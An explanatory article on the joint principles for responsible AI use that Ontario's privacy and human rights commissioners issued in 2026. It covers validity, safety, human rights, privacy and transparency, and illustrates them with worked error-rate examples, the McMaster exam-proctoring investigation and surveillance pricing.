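# Ontario's Joint Principles for the Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence

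## Who issued the principles, and what they cover

*Principles for the Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence* is a guidance document for public institutions in the Canadian province of Ontario. The Ontario Human Rights Commission (OHRC) and the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario (IPC) published it jointly on 21 January 2026. Its six principles are that an artificial intelligence (AI) system should be valid and reliable, safe, privacy protective, human rights affirming, transparent, and accountable. The two bodies consider all six "interconnected and of equal importance". The principles apply from a system's initial design to its retirement. They are not law, but both bodies intend to rely on them when assessing whether an organization's use of AI complies with privacy and human rights law.

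### Two bodies with different powers

The IPC dates from 1987. Ontario's Legislative Assembly appoints the Commissioner, who reports to the Assembly and is independent of the government of the day. The office oversees the province's access and privacy laws. These govern how public institutions, health care providers and children's aid societies handle personal information, and give the public a right to see information that government holds. The IPC's *Role and Mandate* lists the office's tasks, including resolving access-to-information appeals, investigating privacy complaints and commenting on proposed legislation and programs.

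The Ontario Human Rights Commission (OHRC) is older, an arm's-length government agency established in 1961. It works under the Ontario Human Rights Code (the Code), which forbids discrimination on 17 grounds, such as race, sex, disability and age, in five areas of social life, including employment, housing, and both public and private services. The OHRC does not deal with individual complaints, but it can open public inquiries, bring cases about systemic discrimination, and intervene in cases before tribunals and courts.

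A single AI system can easily raise issues for both. Suppose a model scores applicants for a public program from their personal records. The IPC would consider whether the institution had lawful authority to use those records in the model, and the OHRC would consider whether applicants with disabilities receive lower scores. Patricia Kosseim, the Commissioner, and Patricia DeGuire, the OHRC's Chief Commissioner, described a similar division of labour in a letter to the head of Ontario's public service, which the OHRC published as *IPC-OHRC Principles and the OPS AI Directive*. The IPC's role is to see that the collection, use and disclosure of personal information remain lawful, necessary and proportionate as technology changes, and the OHRC's is to identify and eliminate discriminatory practices.

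In *Ontario's Information & Privacy and Human Rights Commissioners issue joint Principles*, the law professor Teresa Scassa argues that AI does not fit easily within the sole jurisdiction of any one regulator, because the personal or de-identified data it depends on has consequences for both privacy and equality. She notes that the IPC has already looked into AI-enabled exam proctoring, AI scribes (software that drafts notes of a medical visit) and campus vending machines with face-detection technology. She expects both the IPC and the OHRC to deal with complaints about AI, though the OHRC's mandate limits it to inquiries and systemic cases.

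### From a call for binding rules to a set of principles

The IPC and the OHRC had worked together on AI once before. In their *Joint statement* on the use of AI technologies of 25 May 2023, they commended a framework for trustworthy AI that the province had proposed in 2021, but also called for "a binding set of robust and granular rules" for the public sector. They argued that AI technologies often rely on immense volumes of personal information that may have been collected unlawfully or protected badly, and that removing names from the data does not fix bias. They also warned that people may find it hard to understand or contest a decision based on an opaque inference, and that generative systems can produce false content for which government must answer. They argued that Ontario could not wait for others to legislate, because neither the European Union's proposed AI Act nor the federal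 government's Bill C-27 would have covered the province's public sector. The two bodies also promised to identify and promote guiding principles together.

Ontario passed the Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act (EDSTA) in 2024, but the Act left the AI requirements to regulations, which the government had still not adopted when the joint principles came out. In a keynote on 27 May 2025, *Privacy and the AI Regulatory Landscape*, Kosseim called EDSTA "no more than an empty shell" and urged the government to write a set of ethical principles into law for every public sector entity in Ontario. The six principles she listed are the same six issued in January 2026, several of them in nearly the same words. The 2026 text is therefore largely material that the IPC had wanted in binding form. Its part on human rights is much fuller than the few lines Kosseim gave the subject in 2025, which is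 presumably the OHRC's contribution.

In Global News' *Ontario watchdogs release strategy for ‘responsible’ use of artificial intelligence*, both commissioners described the guidance as pressing because the province's regulations were still in progress. Kosseim said that AI was "evolving very rapidly" and that the two offices "felt it was urgent to remind institutions of existing obligations". Her office had already received complaints. One, from university students about software that monitored them during an exam, led to an investigation and to guidance on balancing such tools against students' privacy. DeGuire was worried that biases in AI-driven research could harm historically marginalized groups, and she wanted to prepare citizens and institutions beforehand.

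These reasons are partly in tension. Guidance is a suitable way to remind institutions of duties they already have, and should then be judged mainly by how well it explains those duties. But it can only partly substitute for missing rules, because nobody can enforce it as a rule. Scassa sees the joint principles as such a substitute, writing that they fill "a governance gap" left by the province's delay. In the interview Kosseim still hoped for regulations "sooner rather than later", so she evidently did not regard the gap as closed.

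### What counts as an AI system

The IPC and the OHRC took their definition from EDSTA unchanged. It has several parts, and a system must meet all of them:

- It is "machine-based", which leaves out a clerk with a paper scoring sheet.
- It has "explicit or implicit objectives". Nobody need have written the goal down.
- It "infers from the input it receives" in order to produce its outputs. Most of the excluding happens here. A spreadsheet that adds up a column calculates, but in the ordinary sense of the word it infers nothing.
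- Its outputs are things "such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions". The words "such as" leave the list open.
- Those outputs "can influence physical or virtual environments". This is a low bar: a flag on a case file or a rerouted e-mail would clear it.

EDSTA then adds any other system that the government may prescribe by regulation. Since the two bodies adopted this clause along with the rest, a future regulation could presumably also extend the joint principles to more systems.

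The definition is consistent with that of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body whose wording many governments have followed. The IPC and the OHRC describe the OECD's definition as broad and say it covers automated decision-making systems, systems that do work that normally requires human intelligence and skill, generative AI, large language models and the applications built on them, and any emerging innovative use of AI. They also include what they call traditional AI technologies, such as spam filters, other cybersecurity tools and computer vision. The law firm DLA Piper notes in *IPC and OHRC lay down new principles for responsible use of AI* (2026) that Ontario's employment regulations on job postings contain an identical definition, and takes this as a likely sign that the province wants one meaning of AI across its laws.

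### The lifecycle and the roles

An institution should assess its system against the relevant principles at each of five stages. For example, a city would do this for a model meant to predict which applicants qualify for a housing benefit.

1. **Design, data and modelling.** The city sets the objectives, assumptions and requirements. Developers gather past case files, check their quality, and build or choose a model to train on them.
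2. **Verification and validation.** The developers measure performance against the objectives. For this model they would count the eligible people it rejects (false negatives) and the ineligible people it accepts (false positives).
3. **Deployment.** The city puts the model into service and it begins to produce predictions about real applicants.
4. **Operation and monitoring.** Caseworkers act on the outputs while the city tracks performance. Poor results can send the system back to an earlier stage, even to its design.
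5. **Decommissioning.** The city retires the model because it has reached the end of its life, or because it keeps producing unexpected outputs and nobody can correct it.

After decommissioning the system, the city should keep it, its data and its past outputs for as long as the law requires, so that it can explain old decisions and work out whom the faults affected. The endnote crediting the OECD for the lifecycle is attached to the fourth stage, so the fifth, decommissioning, appears to be the two watchdogs' own addition. It is useful in the housing example, where an applicant may learn of a wrongful refusal long after the city has switched the model off.

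An institution's role as "a developer, provider, or user" also affects what it has to assess, but the drafting is loose. A provider is anyone who develops AI systems, which includes training them, or puts them on the market. This definition already covers developers, whom the document doesn't define separately. A user is a staff member or agent of an organization who works with a system's outputs but didn't design or supply the system. The term therefore covers the caseworker but not the applicant who types questions into the city's chatbot, although in everyday speech the applicant would be a user too.

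The city's own role is unclear if it buys the model from a vendor. It is then neither a developer nor a provider, and the endnote defines users only as individual people. Yet the main text expects institutions to carry out assessments in one of these three roles. The sensible reading is that a city "uses" a system through its staff, and the IPC and the OHRC refer elsewhere to "institutions using AI systems". Still, buying from a vendor must be one of the most common ways for a public body to acquire AI, and a definition that covered this case would have helped.

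### A spam filter and a benefits model

The principles clearly cover the spam filter, because the two bodies name it. They also cover the housing model if it learned from past files. It is less clear whether they cover a simpler program that compares an applicant's declared income with a fixed threshold. Such a program hardly "infers" anything, but the list of covered technologies includes automated decision-making systems without qualification. A cautious institution would treat the program as covered.

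Oddly, the same six principles apply to both the junk mail filter and the housing model, because the document has no general risk tiers, that is, classes of system with lighter or heavier duties. It separates high-risk from other uses only in the privacy principle, under which people should be able to opt out of high-risk automated decisions and should have at least a right of review for other automated decisions. Read literally, the other principles mean that a small town should commission impact assessments for its junk mail filter, name a responsible official and publish a plain-language account of how the filter works.

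Kosseim and DeGuire seem to have recognized the problem. They call the joint principles a "versatile and scalable foundation", and in their letter they say they want to make the requirements more specific "without adding burden to users". Several phrases give an institution room to do less. Assessments take place at "relevant" stages against "relevant" principles, impact assessments should be those that are "relevant and appropriate", and the detail of an explanation may vary with its audience. But the principles don't specify how far an institution may scale its effort, so the town has to decide for itself how little is enough for the filter. It will learn whether the IPC agrees only if someone complains.

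Leaving tiers out has some merit, because risk depends on the setting as much as on the technology. A spam filter in a benefits office could divert messages in imperfect English and cause an applicant to miss a deadline, yet a tier for "traditional" tools would have let it through with little scrutiny. But tiers can be based on how a system is used and its consequences, and the IPC recommended a risk-based statutory framework when it commented on the bill that created EDSTA. A few worked examples of low-risk uses would have addressed most of the concern about burden.

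### Whom the principles address

On their face, the joint principles are for the public sector. The IPC and the OHRC open by stressing responsible adoption "by the Ontario public sector and the broader public sector", which includes publicly funded bodies outside the ministries, such as hospitals and universities. The official release, *Privacy and Human Rights Commissions release joint principles for responsible use* (2026), also refers to "public sector organizations". Private companies appear in the text as suppliers. The privacy principle applies to developers and providers as well as users, and vendors should design and describe their systems so that the institutions buying them can understand how they work.

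Reports soon described a broader audience for the principles. Global News wrote that they would help the private sector as well as government. In the release, Kosseim spoke of guardrails for "public institutions", which Law Times' *Ontario privacy commissioner, human rights commission publish joint principles on AI adoption* paraphrased as "organizations". Law firms also differed on the audience. DWW, in *Joint Principles for Responsible Use of AI Released*, and Lerners, in *AI Governance Reimagined* (2026), mentioned only the public sector. Torkin Manes introduced the principles as a guide for "organizations" in *New Framework for Canadian AI Governance*, and DLA Piper advised any organization that develops, deploys or uses AI in Ontario to check its alignment with them. Torys gives the most careful account in *Ontario's IPC and OHRC issue principles for responsible AI use* (2026), explaining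 that the principles apply primarily to the broader public sector, but that institutions may pass the expectations down to the businesses that serve them.

Since then the OHRC has moved towards the wider reading. In November 2026 it warned that surveillance pricing, in which a retailer uses AI and personal data to set a different price for each customer, could violate the Code. Dino (2026), in *Ontario Human Rights Commission warns surveillance pricing could violate Human Rights Code*, reports that it urged businesses considering such technology to consult the joint principles and its human rights impact assessment for AI. This fits its mandate, because the Code binds private shops and employers. The IPC's mandate does not extend to ordinary retailers. A private firm outside health care and child and family services therefore has reason to read the document as a guide to its duties under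 the Code, but much less reason to expect the IPC to hold it to the privacy parts. Privacy regulators across Canada have also used the six principles beyond their first audience. In an October 2026 resolution on AI in health care and research, they asked governments to balance support for innovation with legislation ensuring that AI systems meet the same six principles.

### Guidance that the watchdogs will use

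Institutions are "strongly encouraged" to adopt the joint principles, and the two issuing bodies say the concepts in them "will ground our assessment" of how organizations adopt AI. Torys concludes that the principles do not necessarily add legal obligations, and DLA Piper calls them non-binding. Section 30 of the Code gives the OHRC the power to approve policies, but the two bodies do not invoke it here and use the word "guidance" in their letter.

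The word "must" nevertheless appears throughout the text, and the release states that public sector organizations "must ensure" that their systems satisfy all six principles. Some of these sentences restate the law, as when the IPC and the OHRC write that developers, providers and users must comply with privacy statutes. Others go further, such as the statement that a system "must meet independent testing standards." The IPC and the OHRC cite no statute for this, and an institution does not break the law merely by skipping such tests.

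It has taken a risk, though. If a privacy complaint follows, the IPC will decide it under the statutes, but its investigators will ask the questions in the joint principles, and an institution without test results will have little to show them. The IPC also has stronger powers than it used to. According to Lexpert's *Ontario privacy commissioner highlights FIPPA, MFIPPA reforms in 2025 annual report* (2026), the 2024 legislation strengthened its oversight of provincial institutions, and similar reforms for municipal ones followed in 2026.

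## Validity, safety and human rights

A system can satisfy one of these three principles and still fail another. In an invented example, a city's tool screens 10,000 applicants for a housing benefit and flags those it predicts to be ineligible. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that all 10,000 are in fact eligible, so that every flag is an error. The applicants fall into two groups:

| | Applicants | Wrongly flagged | Error rate |
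|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 9,000 | 360 | 4% |
| Group B | 1,000 | 140 | 14% |
| All | 10,000 | 500 | 5% |

A manager who reads only the bottom row sees that the tool is right 95% of the time, but misses that group B's error rate is 3.5 times group A's. Group B makes up 10% of the applicants and 28% of the people wrongly flagged. Chance is not a plausible explanation for this gap, because at the overall error rate of 5%, a group of 1,000 would have about 50 wrong flags, plus or minus about seven, and group B has 140.

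### Valid and reliable

The IPC and the OHRC consider an AI system valid if objective evidence shows that it meets the requirements of a specified use, and it must also meet independent testing standards. It is reliable if it performs consistently for a specified period in the setting where people will use it. It is robust if it maintains that performance under other conditions, especially where outcomes may differ among Ontario's communities. Accuracy concerns whether people can reasonably accept the system's results as true.

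A tool's accuracy depends partly on its input. If a clerk types an extra zero into a poor family's income, even a perfect eligibility model will flag the family as earning too much to qualify. Tests on clean records will not reveal this problem, so the city has to check its records as well as its model.

The two bodies name no testing standard and set no maximum error rate. If the city had decided beforehand to accept wrong flags for 5% of applicants, the invented tool would barely pass overall, but it would do badly on robustness because its performance drops sharply for a tenth of the people it screens.

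Supply Ontario, the province's procurement agency, tested AI scribes before approving vendors. It gave every bidder the same two simulated recordings of medical visits, and medical professionals judged the resulting notes. According to the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), the notes from all 20 approved vendors contained errors. Twelve systems recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed. Nine invented information, such as a finding of "no masses" that nobody had mentioned, and 17 missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one test. Accuracy counted for 20 of 530 points, compared with 159 for a presence in Ontario. A vendor could score zero on accuracy and still win approval.

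Two recordings can expose errors but are far too few to establish reliability. The vendors also produced their notes offline, so they could have run each recording several times and submitted the best result. The consultant Will Falk objects that the evaluation took place several years ago and that newer systems are better (Canadian Healthcare Technology, 2026). They may well be, although the list of approved vendors only took effect in April 2025. Under this principle, an institution would still need new tests to show the improvement.

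Validity arguably has to be judged for the scribe and the doctor together, so defenders of the scribes can also fairly reply that a doctor reads each note before relying on it. But although guidelines told doctors to check the notes, the software did not make them confirm that they had. The IPC issued its own guidance on scribes a week after the joint principles, which set out the six principles, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario released guidance on AI scribes*.

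A public body can break the law by using an unproven tool, even if nobody has shown that the tool is wrong. In *Ewert v. Canada (Correctional Service)* (2018), a Métis prisoner challenged the psychological and statistical tools that the federal prison service used to assess inmates, including their risk of reoffending. The tools had been developed mostly with non-Indigenous people. The majority of the Supreme Court of Canada held that the service had broken its governing statute because it knew of concerns about the tools and had not taken reasonable steps to make sure they gave accurate results for Indigenous inmates. The Court rejected Mr. Ewert's arguments under the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, the constitutional guarantee of individual rights against government. The claim he won would fall under validity and robustness in the joint principles. The statute covers only federal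 prisons, but an Ontario city using an untested screening tool would similarly lack evidence that its results are accurate.

### Safe

Safety covers the harm a system causes, even when its outputs are correct. In September 2024, an AI transcription tool at an Ontario hospital recorded a meeting in which staff discussed patients, and automatically sent the notes to current and former staff. The Auditor General cites this as a privacy breach, and perfectly accurate notes would have made the breach worse.

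The safety principle says institutions must prevent harm that infringes human rights, including privacy and freedom from discrimination. Their monitoring should support human life, physical and mental health, economic security and the environment, although pollution does not necessarily infringe anyone's rights under Ontario's Human Rights Code. Systems should also withstand unexpected events and deliberate attacks, partly through strong cyber security.

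Assessing the invented tool's safety means considering all 500 people it wrongly flags, 360 of whom are in group A. The severity of the harm depends on what a flag does. An applicant may never notice if a caseworker rereads the file the next morning, but if the flag stops a payment, 500 households could miss their rent.

Any new use of a system needs its own comprehensive assessment. Ontario's Document Verification Service, for example, uses face recognition to check the identity of people who register for online government services. The province expects people to use it later to access social assistance and health programs. Even if the software stays the same, a false rejection that once delayed a registration could then keep someone from income they need.

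Institutions should also switch off a system, temporarily or permanently, when it becomes unsafe, and then review the harm to individuals and groups. The city would have to find and reopen the 500 files. The IPC and the OHRC do not define when a system counts as unsafe. Switching one off can also cause harm if people have no other way to get a service, so an institution has to keep an alternative running if it wants to be able to stop the system.

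The two bodies also expect safe systems to make unexpected outputs evident. This is difficult for an AI scribe, because an invented "no masses found" looks the same as a true one. To catch such errors, a clinic would have to compare a sample of its notes with the recordings.

### Human rights affirming

Institutions must prevent and remedy discrimination and ensure that the benefits of AI are universal. The standard is substantive equality, which takes historical and ongoing barriers into account, so identical treatment is not enough if it leaves a protected group worse off. The OHRC explains that formal equality, which means giving everyone the same or similar treatment, ignores these barriers and can perpetuate inequality.

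Adverse impact discrimination occurs when a rule that seems neutral harms a protected group. The OHRC gives the example of an employer who requires male staff to be clean-shaven and so refuses to hire a Sikh man whose religion forbids shaving. Although the employer did not intend to exclude Sikhs, it should change the rule to allow an exception unless that would cost too much or endanger health or safety.

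The hypothetical tool may work in the same way. If the members of group B share an ethnic origin or a disability, the gap between 14% and 4% is evidence of adverse impact, even if the overall figure is good. If all they share is that they applied on a Friday, the Code does not protect them as a group, but the city would still have a validity problem.

Closing the gap is not enough either, because the city could equalize the two rates by making the tool worse for group A. At a rate of 14%, the tool would wrongly flag 1,260 people in that group and 1,400 in all. This would remove the disparity, but the tool would be less valid and would harm nearly three times as many people. This is a good reason to treat the principles as interconnected.

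The principle also requires governments to respect Charter freedoms that have little to do with equality, namely freedom of expression, peaceful assembly and association. The IPC and the OHRC take this to mean, among other things, that a government must not use AI to "unduly target" people who join a public or social movement, or place marginalized groups under "excessive surveillance". If a police force ran face recognition on footage of a march and stored the names, some marchers would stay away from the next march, even if the software identified everyone correctly and worked equally well for every ethnic group. Better accuracy would make this problem worse. The words "unduly" and "excessive" leave room for some uses, presumably including a search for one person who committed an assault at the march, but the two bodies do not specify which uses are acceptable.

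### What non-uniform use means

The most puzzling advice in the joint principles is that institutions "should avoid the uniform use of AI systems with diverse groups". The reason, Scassa notes, is that uniform use could lead to adverse impact discrimination. But the IPC and the OHRC give no example of what an institution should do instead, and there are at least three possibilities.

Under the mildest option, the city would test its tool separately on each group instead of assuming that a tool that works for one population works for another. It would correct or withhold the tool where it fails. These tests need enough people from each group. The Auditor General found that a vendor had tested the Document Verification Service on 214 individuals, a group that the vendor's own report called "too small" and insufficiently diverse. If a minority made up 5% of those 214, the test would include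 about 11 of its members. A system that wrongly rejects 14% of that minority would have roughly one chance in five of rejecting none of the 11.

An institution can also keep one standard but offer more than one way to meet it. The ministry responsible for the Document Verification Service says it has since added more diverse testing and an in-person alternative for people who cannot or do not want to use the face check. The in-person alternative is a practical example of non-uniform use, but a trip to an office takes longer than a video on a phone. If one group has to make most of the trips, some of the inequality remains.

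The most controversial option is to use different cut-offs, so that the city would require a higher score before flagging anyone in group B. That would reduce the 140 wrong flags, but two applicants with the same score could then be treated differently because of a protected characteristic. In a real caseload, where some applicants are ineligible, the city would also miss more ineligible applicants in group B.

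Ontario law sometimes allows open differences in treatment. The OHRC explains that under section 14 of the Code, a program is not discriminatory if its purpose is to relieve hardship or economic disadvantage, or to help disadvantaged groups, and that an organization needs no permission to start one. Mondaq describes a case in which the Human Rights Tribunal of Ontario relied on section 14 to dismiss a complaint about a job posting open only to women. It is much less clear that a second cut-off meant to compensate for a faulty score would qualify. Better data, separate testing and a human check before a flag has any effect would reduce the harm to group B without that legal risk, so a city should try them first.

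### The human rights impact assessment

The OHRC had already published a method for working through such questions, with the Law Commission of Ontario, a law reform body. The Law Commission of Ontario and Ontario Human Rights Commission's *Human Rights AI Impact Assessment* (2024) is a questionnaire for public and private organizations. They should complete it when they first explore an idea, before anyone outside the organization gets access to the system, within 90 days of a material change, and once a year. The city would proceed as follows:

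1. In questions 1 to 4 it describes the tool's purpose, who benefits, who could suffer, and why it prefers AI to the alternatives.
2. Questions 5 to 13 determine whether the tool is high risk. The city's tool is, because it influences decisions about housing. Biometrics, behaviour tracking, a history of discrimination in the field and likely effects on a disadvantaged group also count. An organization that finds no high risk can stop here.
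3. In questions 14 to 19, after building the tool but before deploying it, the city compares results across protected grounds. It also looks for proxies, such as a postal code that stands in for race or a gap in employment that stands in for sex.
4. Questions 20 to 22 deal with whether a difference is permissible. The city considers whether the tool serves a special program, whether a flag harms people, and whether it has a justifiable reason. For the last it needs evidence that any alternative would cause undue hardship, judged by health, safety or cost.
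5. In questions 23 to 26 it considers accommodation, meaning arrangements for people who cannot use the system as it stands, and the interests of children.
6. The answers place the tool in one of six categories. In the most serious, where differences have no justification, the city should consider limiting the tool or abandoning it.
7. A second part contains 33 questions on reducing the risk, through internal procedures, disclosure and better data, consultation, and testing.

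If group B has a protected characteristic, the invented tool belongs in the most serious category unless the city can justify the gap. The city cannot defend the tool by arguing that the overall error is only 5%, or that 14% is still low. The Law Commission of Ontario and the OHRC write that no percentage of discrimination is acceptable in Canadian law, and that there is no universal measure of how large a disparity must be to show discrimination. The pattern has to be significant and more than chance, and here it clearly is. The city also cannot use ignorance as a defence, even if privacy law kept it from learning applicants' ethnic origin.

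The questionnaire also lists several measures of fairness and leaves the organization to choose one and defend it. Equal false positive rates are the natural measure for wrongful flags. Another measure is equal predictive value, meaning that a flag is equally likely to be correct in either group. The choice matters because an imperfect tool generally cannot equalize false positive rates, false negative rates and predictive value at once if ineligibility is more common in one group. The two commissions sensibly treat these measures as separate from the legal analysis.

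The scoring instructions contain a serious mistake. Question 22 is whether the organization has a justifiable reason for the difference, and according to the note beneath it, a "no" means the difference is probably not discrimination. This is backwards and contradicts the definition of the worst category, which includes a "no" to the same question. Question 21 has a similar fault, because a "yes", meaning that the tool harms people, is enough to place it among the permitted exceptions. A city that followed these instructions literally could clear a discriminatory tool, although the explanatory text makes the intended meaning plain. The two commissions warn that completing the questionnaire gives no protection from liability.

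Even so, it provides a way to sort minor systems from serious ones, which the joint principles lack. For example, text editors and navigation tools do not count as systems that influence decisions, so a town can usually assess them with a few questions.

### Surveillance pricing

The OHRC's November 2026 warning about surveillance pricing shows that the Code extends well beyond government. Dino reports three hypothetical cases, in which a woman pays more than men for a late-night ride, a person with a mobility disability pays more for food delivery, and an Asian customer pays more for decorations before Lunar New Year. The OHRC stressed that whether a practice violates the Code depends on its effect, whatever the business intended. A pricing model could therefore discriminate without receiving a customer's sex or race, if it learned to charge more based on purchases or travel times that correlate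 with them.

A model's validity does not excuse discrimination. A retailer's model may correctly predict that disabled customers will pay more for delivery because they have fewer alternatives, and so work as the retailer intended.

The Code fills part of a gap in the law. The Tyee (2026) argues that existing Canadian rules do not quite cover surveillance pricing, and that privacy law governs consent to data collection but not the use of that data to set prices. Manitoba's government introduced a bill in March 2026 to ban the practice. The federal privacy commissioner told a parliamentary committee in November that he would develop guidance on how current privacy law applies to surveillance pricing (Karadeglija, 2026).

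Under human rights law, a shop that charges more to customers in a hurry does not discriminate on a protected ground, unless being in a hurry is a proxy for something like family status. Customers who each see only their own price will also struggle to discover that a protected group pays more. The retailer can find out much more easily, by comparing the prices it charges different groups before a customer complains.

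## Privacy, transparency and accountability

A retailer that compares its prices across protected groups, or a city that compares error rates, has to know which group each person belongs to. It therefore has to hold more personal data, some of it sensitive, although under the privacy principle, institutions should hold less.

### Privacy protective

The IPC and the OHRC want institutions to practise privacy by design, which means finding and reducing privacy risks before a system exists. For example, a hospital planning a tool to predict missed appointments would decide at the design stage which parts of the patient record the tool receives, who sees the predictions and when the hospital deletes them.

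The institution also needs clear lawful authority to collect, process, retain and use the data. Authority for one purpose does not automatically extend to another. A hospital allowed to keep appointment records for scheduling may still have no right to train a commercial model on them.

Data minimization means using only the personal information that the purpose requires. To use less of it, the two bodies recommend de-identification, which removes or alters details that point to a person, and synthetic data, which are artificial records that imitate the patterns in real ones. However, de-identified records can reveal identities when someone combines them with other information, and synthetic records will poorly represent a minority that barely appears in the real data.

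In an endnote, the IPC and the OHRC acknowledge that AI strains traditional privacy law. AI systems tend to work best with large and varied data, developers reuse information that people gave for other reasons, and a model may retain what it learned after its owner deletes the training records. The two bodies offer no solution to the last problem. If a hospital trains a model on a patient's record that it should not have used, deleting the record does not remove its influence on the model, and the hospital may have to retrain the model.

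Institutions should tell people whether, when and why an AI system uses their information and, where appropriate, let them see and correct it. As Scassa notes, this extends to personal data that the system generates. For example, an applicant's file may label her "likely ineligible" even though she gave her income and address correctly. She cannot correct a prediction the way she would correct a birth date, but the institution can fix any wrong inputs and run the model again, record her objection, or delete the label.

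The two protections against automated decisions, review and opting out, apply at different stages. In a review, a person can reconsider a decision after an automated system has made it. People who opt out of a high-risk decision that could materially affect their well-being have a human make it from the start. A review may be enough for a library fine, but someone refused a housing benefit could be evicted before the review takes place.

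The IPC and the OHRC do not define "high risk" here, although the OHRC's human rights impact assessment has a test for it. They also do not say whether a decision still counts as automated when an official signs it. An agency could argue that its caseworkers make every decision, so applicants have no automated decision to opt out of. The IPC's investigation of McMaster University suggests that the IPC would not find this argument convincing.

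### Exam proctoring at McMaster

In January 2021, a student complained to the IPC about the software McMaster used to monitor online exams. The student did not want the university to know who had complained, so the IPC opened an investigation in its own name. Kosseim gave her findings in the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *Privacy Complaint PI21-00001* (2024) on 28 February 2024, nearly two years before the joint principles.

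McMaster used two programs from a company called Respondus. LockDown Browser stops students from opening other files or searching the internet during an exam, and collects little more than a name and a course. Respondus Monitor is far more intrusive:

1. It captures the student's photo identification and records video and audio throughout the exam.
2. It tracks facial expression, posture, direction of gaze and speech.
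3. It compares the results with a baseline from other recordings and with other students taking the same exam.
4. It sends the instructor a report of suspicious events. The instructor can talk to the student, and can ask the university's Academic Integrity Office for the recording.

Kosseim found no fault with how LockDown Browser collected and used data. She also found that Monitor's collection was lawful, because running exams is a lawful activity of the university and each item of data was "technically necessary" for the software to work. This reasoning is the least convincing part of her decision, because even a very intrusive tool can pass if an institution only has to show that the tool needs the data. The Ontario Court of Appeal had set a stricter test in *Cash Converters* (2007), which held that merely helpful information is not necessary and that a public body must take another route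 if one achieves the same purpose. In-person exams were possible again by 2024, but Kosseim took the purpose to be proctoring online exams and accepted that McMaster might have legitimate reasons to continue them.

McMaster did worse on notice and use. Students had to search several web pages to learn what the university did with their information. Respondus also took random samples of recordings to improve its product, and could share them with researchers under contract. McMaster described this data as anonymized. Kosseim disagreed, because a recording of a student can identify them even without a name. She found that students would not reasonably expect their university to let a company use exam recordings for its own commercial purposes. Respondus had said it did not use data from the European Union or California this way, so it could evidently run the service without doing so.

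She made seven recommendations. McMaster should:

- give students one clear and complete notice;
- obtain a written promise that Respondus would stop using their data for product improvement or research without consent, and suspend Monitor if the company did not promptly give one;
- have Respondus confirm that it would treat all recordings as personal data;
- require prompt warning if the authorities compelled Respondus to disclose data;
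- require the company to delete the university's data at least once a year;
- check that uninstalling LockDown Browser removes all of it;
- adopt further safeguards for AI.

The last recommendation went beyond what privacy law required, since Ontario had no AI legislation for the public sector at the time. It included an algorithmic impact assessment, consultation with students, closer scrutiny of the training data, continued monitoring for bias and an informal way to challenge a flag. It also included letting students opt out of the software and take exams in person. McMaster already offered human proctoring over Zoom as a disability accommodation, which 34 students used in 2020–21, but Kosseim wanted every student to have a choice. She recommended this even though an instructor, not the software, decided whether to pursue a case, so having a person make the final decision may not exempt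 an institution from offering an opt-out.

McMaster stopped using Monitor on 1 May 2025 and kept LockDown Browser available on request, according to *Respondus*, a MacPherson Institute guidance page for the university's instructors. The institute gives no reason, so it is unclear how much the investigation influenced the decision.

### Collecting less data and testing for bias

Kosseim cited research suggesting that proctoring software flags people with darker skin more often, and a concern that some disabilities cause movements or speech that trigger false flags. She made no finding of discrimination because human rights law is outside her mandate. To check whether Monitor flagged these groups of McMaster students more often, the university would have needed data on students' skin tone and disabilities, as well as the biometric data that had already raised concern.

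Under the privacy principle, institutions should limit personal information to what they need, but should also adjust training data to reduce bias, which is hard to do without knowing who is in the data. The IPC and the OHRC do not explain how to reconcile these aims. Canada's federal, provincial and territorial privacy regulators raise the same two concerns in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health and Health Research* (2026), a resolution they adopted in September and released in October. They warn that AI systems may re-identify patients from de-identified data, and that patients from poorly represented minorities may receive wrong diagnoses. Collecting more data about a small minority helps make diagnoses more accurate but can make re-identification more likely, because its members are the easiest to pick out.

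The two aims do not strictly contradict each other. If an institution makes bias testing one of its stated purposes, some group data is necessary for that purpose. The harder question is how much. The *Cash Converters* test is a useful guide because it rules out data that would merely be helpful. The city with the benefits screening tool, for example, would not need the ethnic origin of all 10,000 applicants. A random sample of 2,000 would contain about 200 members of group B. The tool would wrongly flag about 28 of them, compared with the eight it would flag at group A's error rate, and chance would be unlikely to explain that difference.

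The city could ask the sampled applicants to volunteer the information, store the answers where caseworkers cannot see them, and delete them after the test. Its notice should mention the testing from the start, since McMaster was faulted partly for a use of their information that students had no reason to expect. People who distrust the city may not answer a voluntary survey, and they may be the ones the tool treats worst.

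Another option is to test the system on people who are not clients. Respondus ran a fairness study on Casual Conversations, a research collection of videos, and found more errors for the darkest skin tones in poor light. A study like this requires nothing from students, but it cannot show how often students at a particular university take exams in poorly lit rooms. It therefore reduces but does not eliminate the need for local data.

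### Transparent

The IPC and the OHRC divide transparency into four qualities. A system is *visible* if the public can learn how it works in general, what it is for, where its personal data came from and how it may affect people. Institutions must also tell people when they are interacting with AI or reading something it generated. A system is *understandable* if the institution can explain how the technology works and why it makes errors. It is *explainable* if the institution can describe the process and the reasons behind its outputs, in as much detail as the audience needs. It is *traceable* if the institution can compile a thorough record of the model, its data and its performance.

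Suppose a city buys a chatbot to answer questions about housing benefits. The chatbot runs on a commercial large language model, and the vendor refuses to disclose how it trained the model or what data it used.

| Quality | What the city can do | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | Label the chatbot and publish its purpose and impact assessments | Name the sources of personal data in the training set |
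| Understandable | Explain that the model generates likely text and can state falsehoods fluently | Explain why it makes more errors on some topics |
| Explainable | Show the question, the instructions and the documents the model received | Give the full reason for a particular answer |
| Traceable | Record versions, settings, test results and failures | Record what the training data contained and who labelled it |

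Even a more open vendor would have difficulty explaining the chatbot's answers, because researchers cannot yet fully work out from a large model's calculations why it gave a particular answer. If a resident asks the chatbot to explain an answer, the explanation may have little to do with how it produced that answer. The city can partly avoid this problem by having the chatbot quote the relevant benefit rule with each answer, so that residents can check the answer against the rule.

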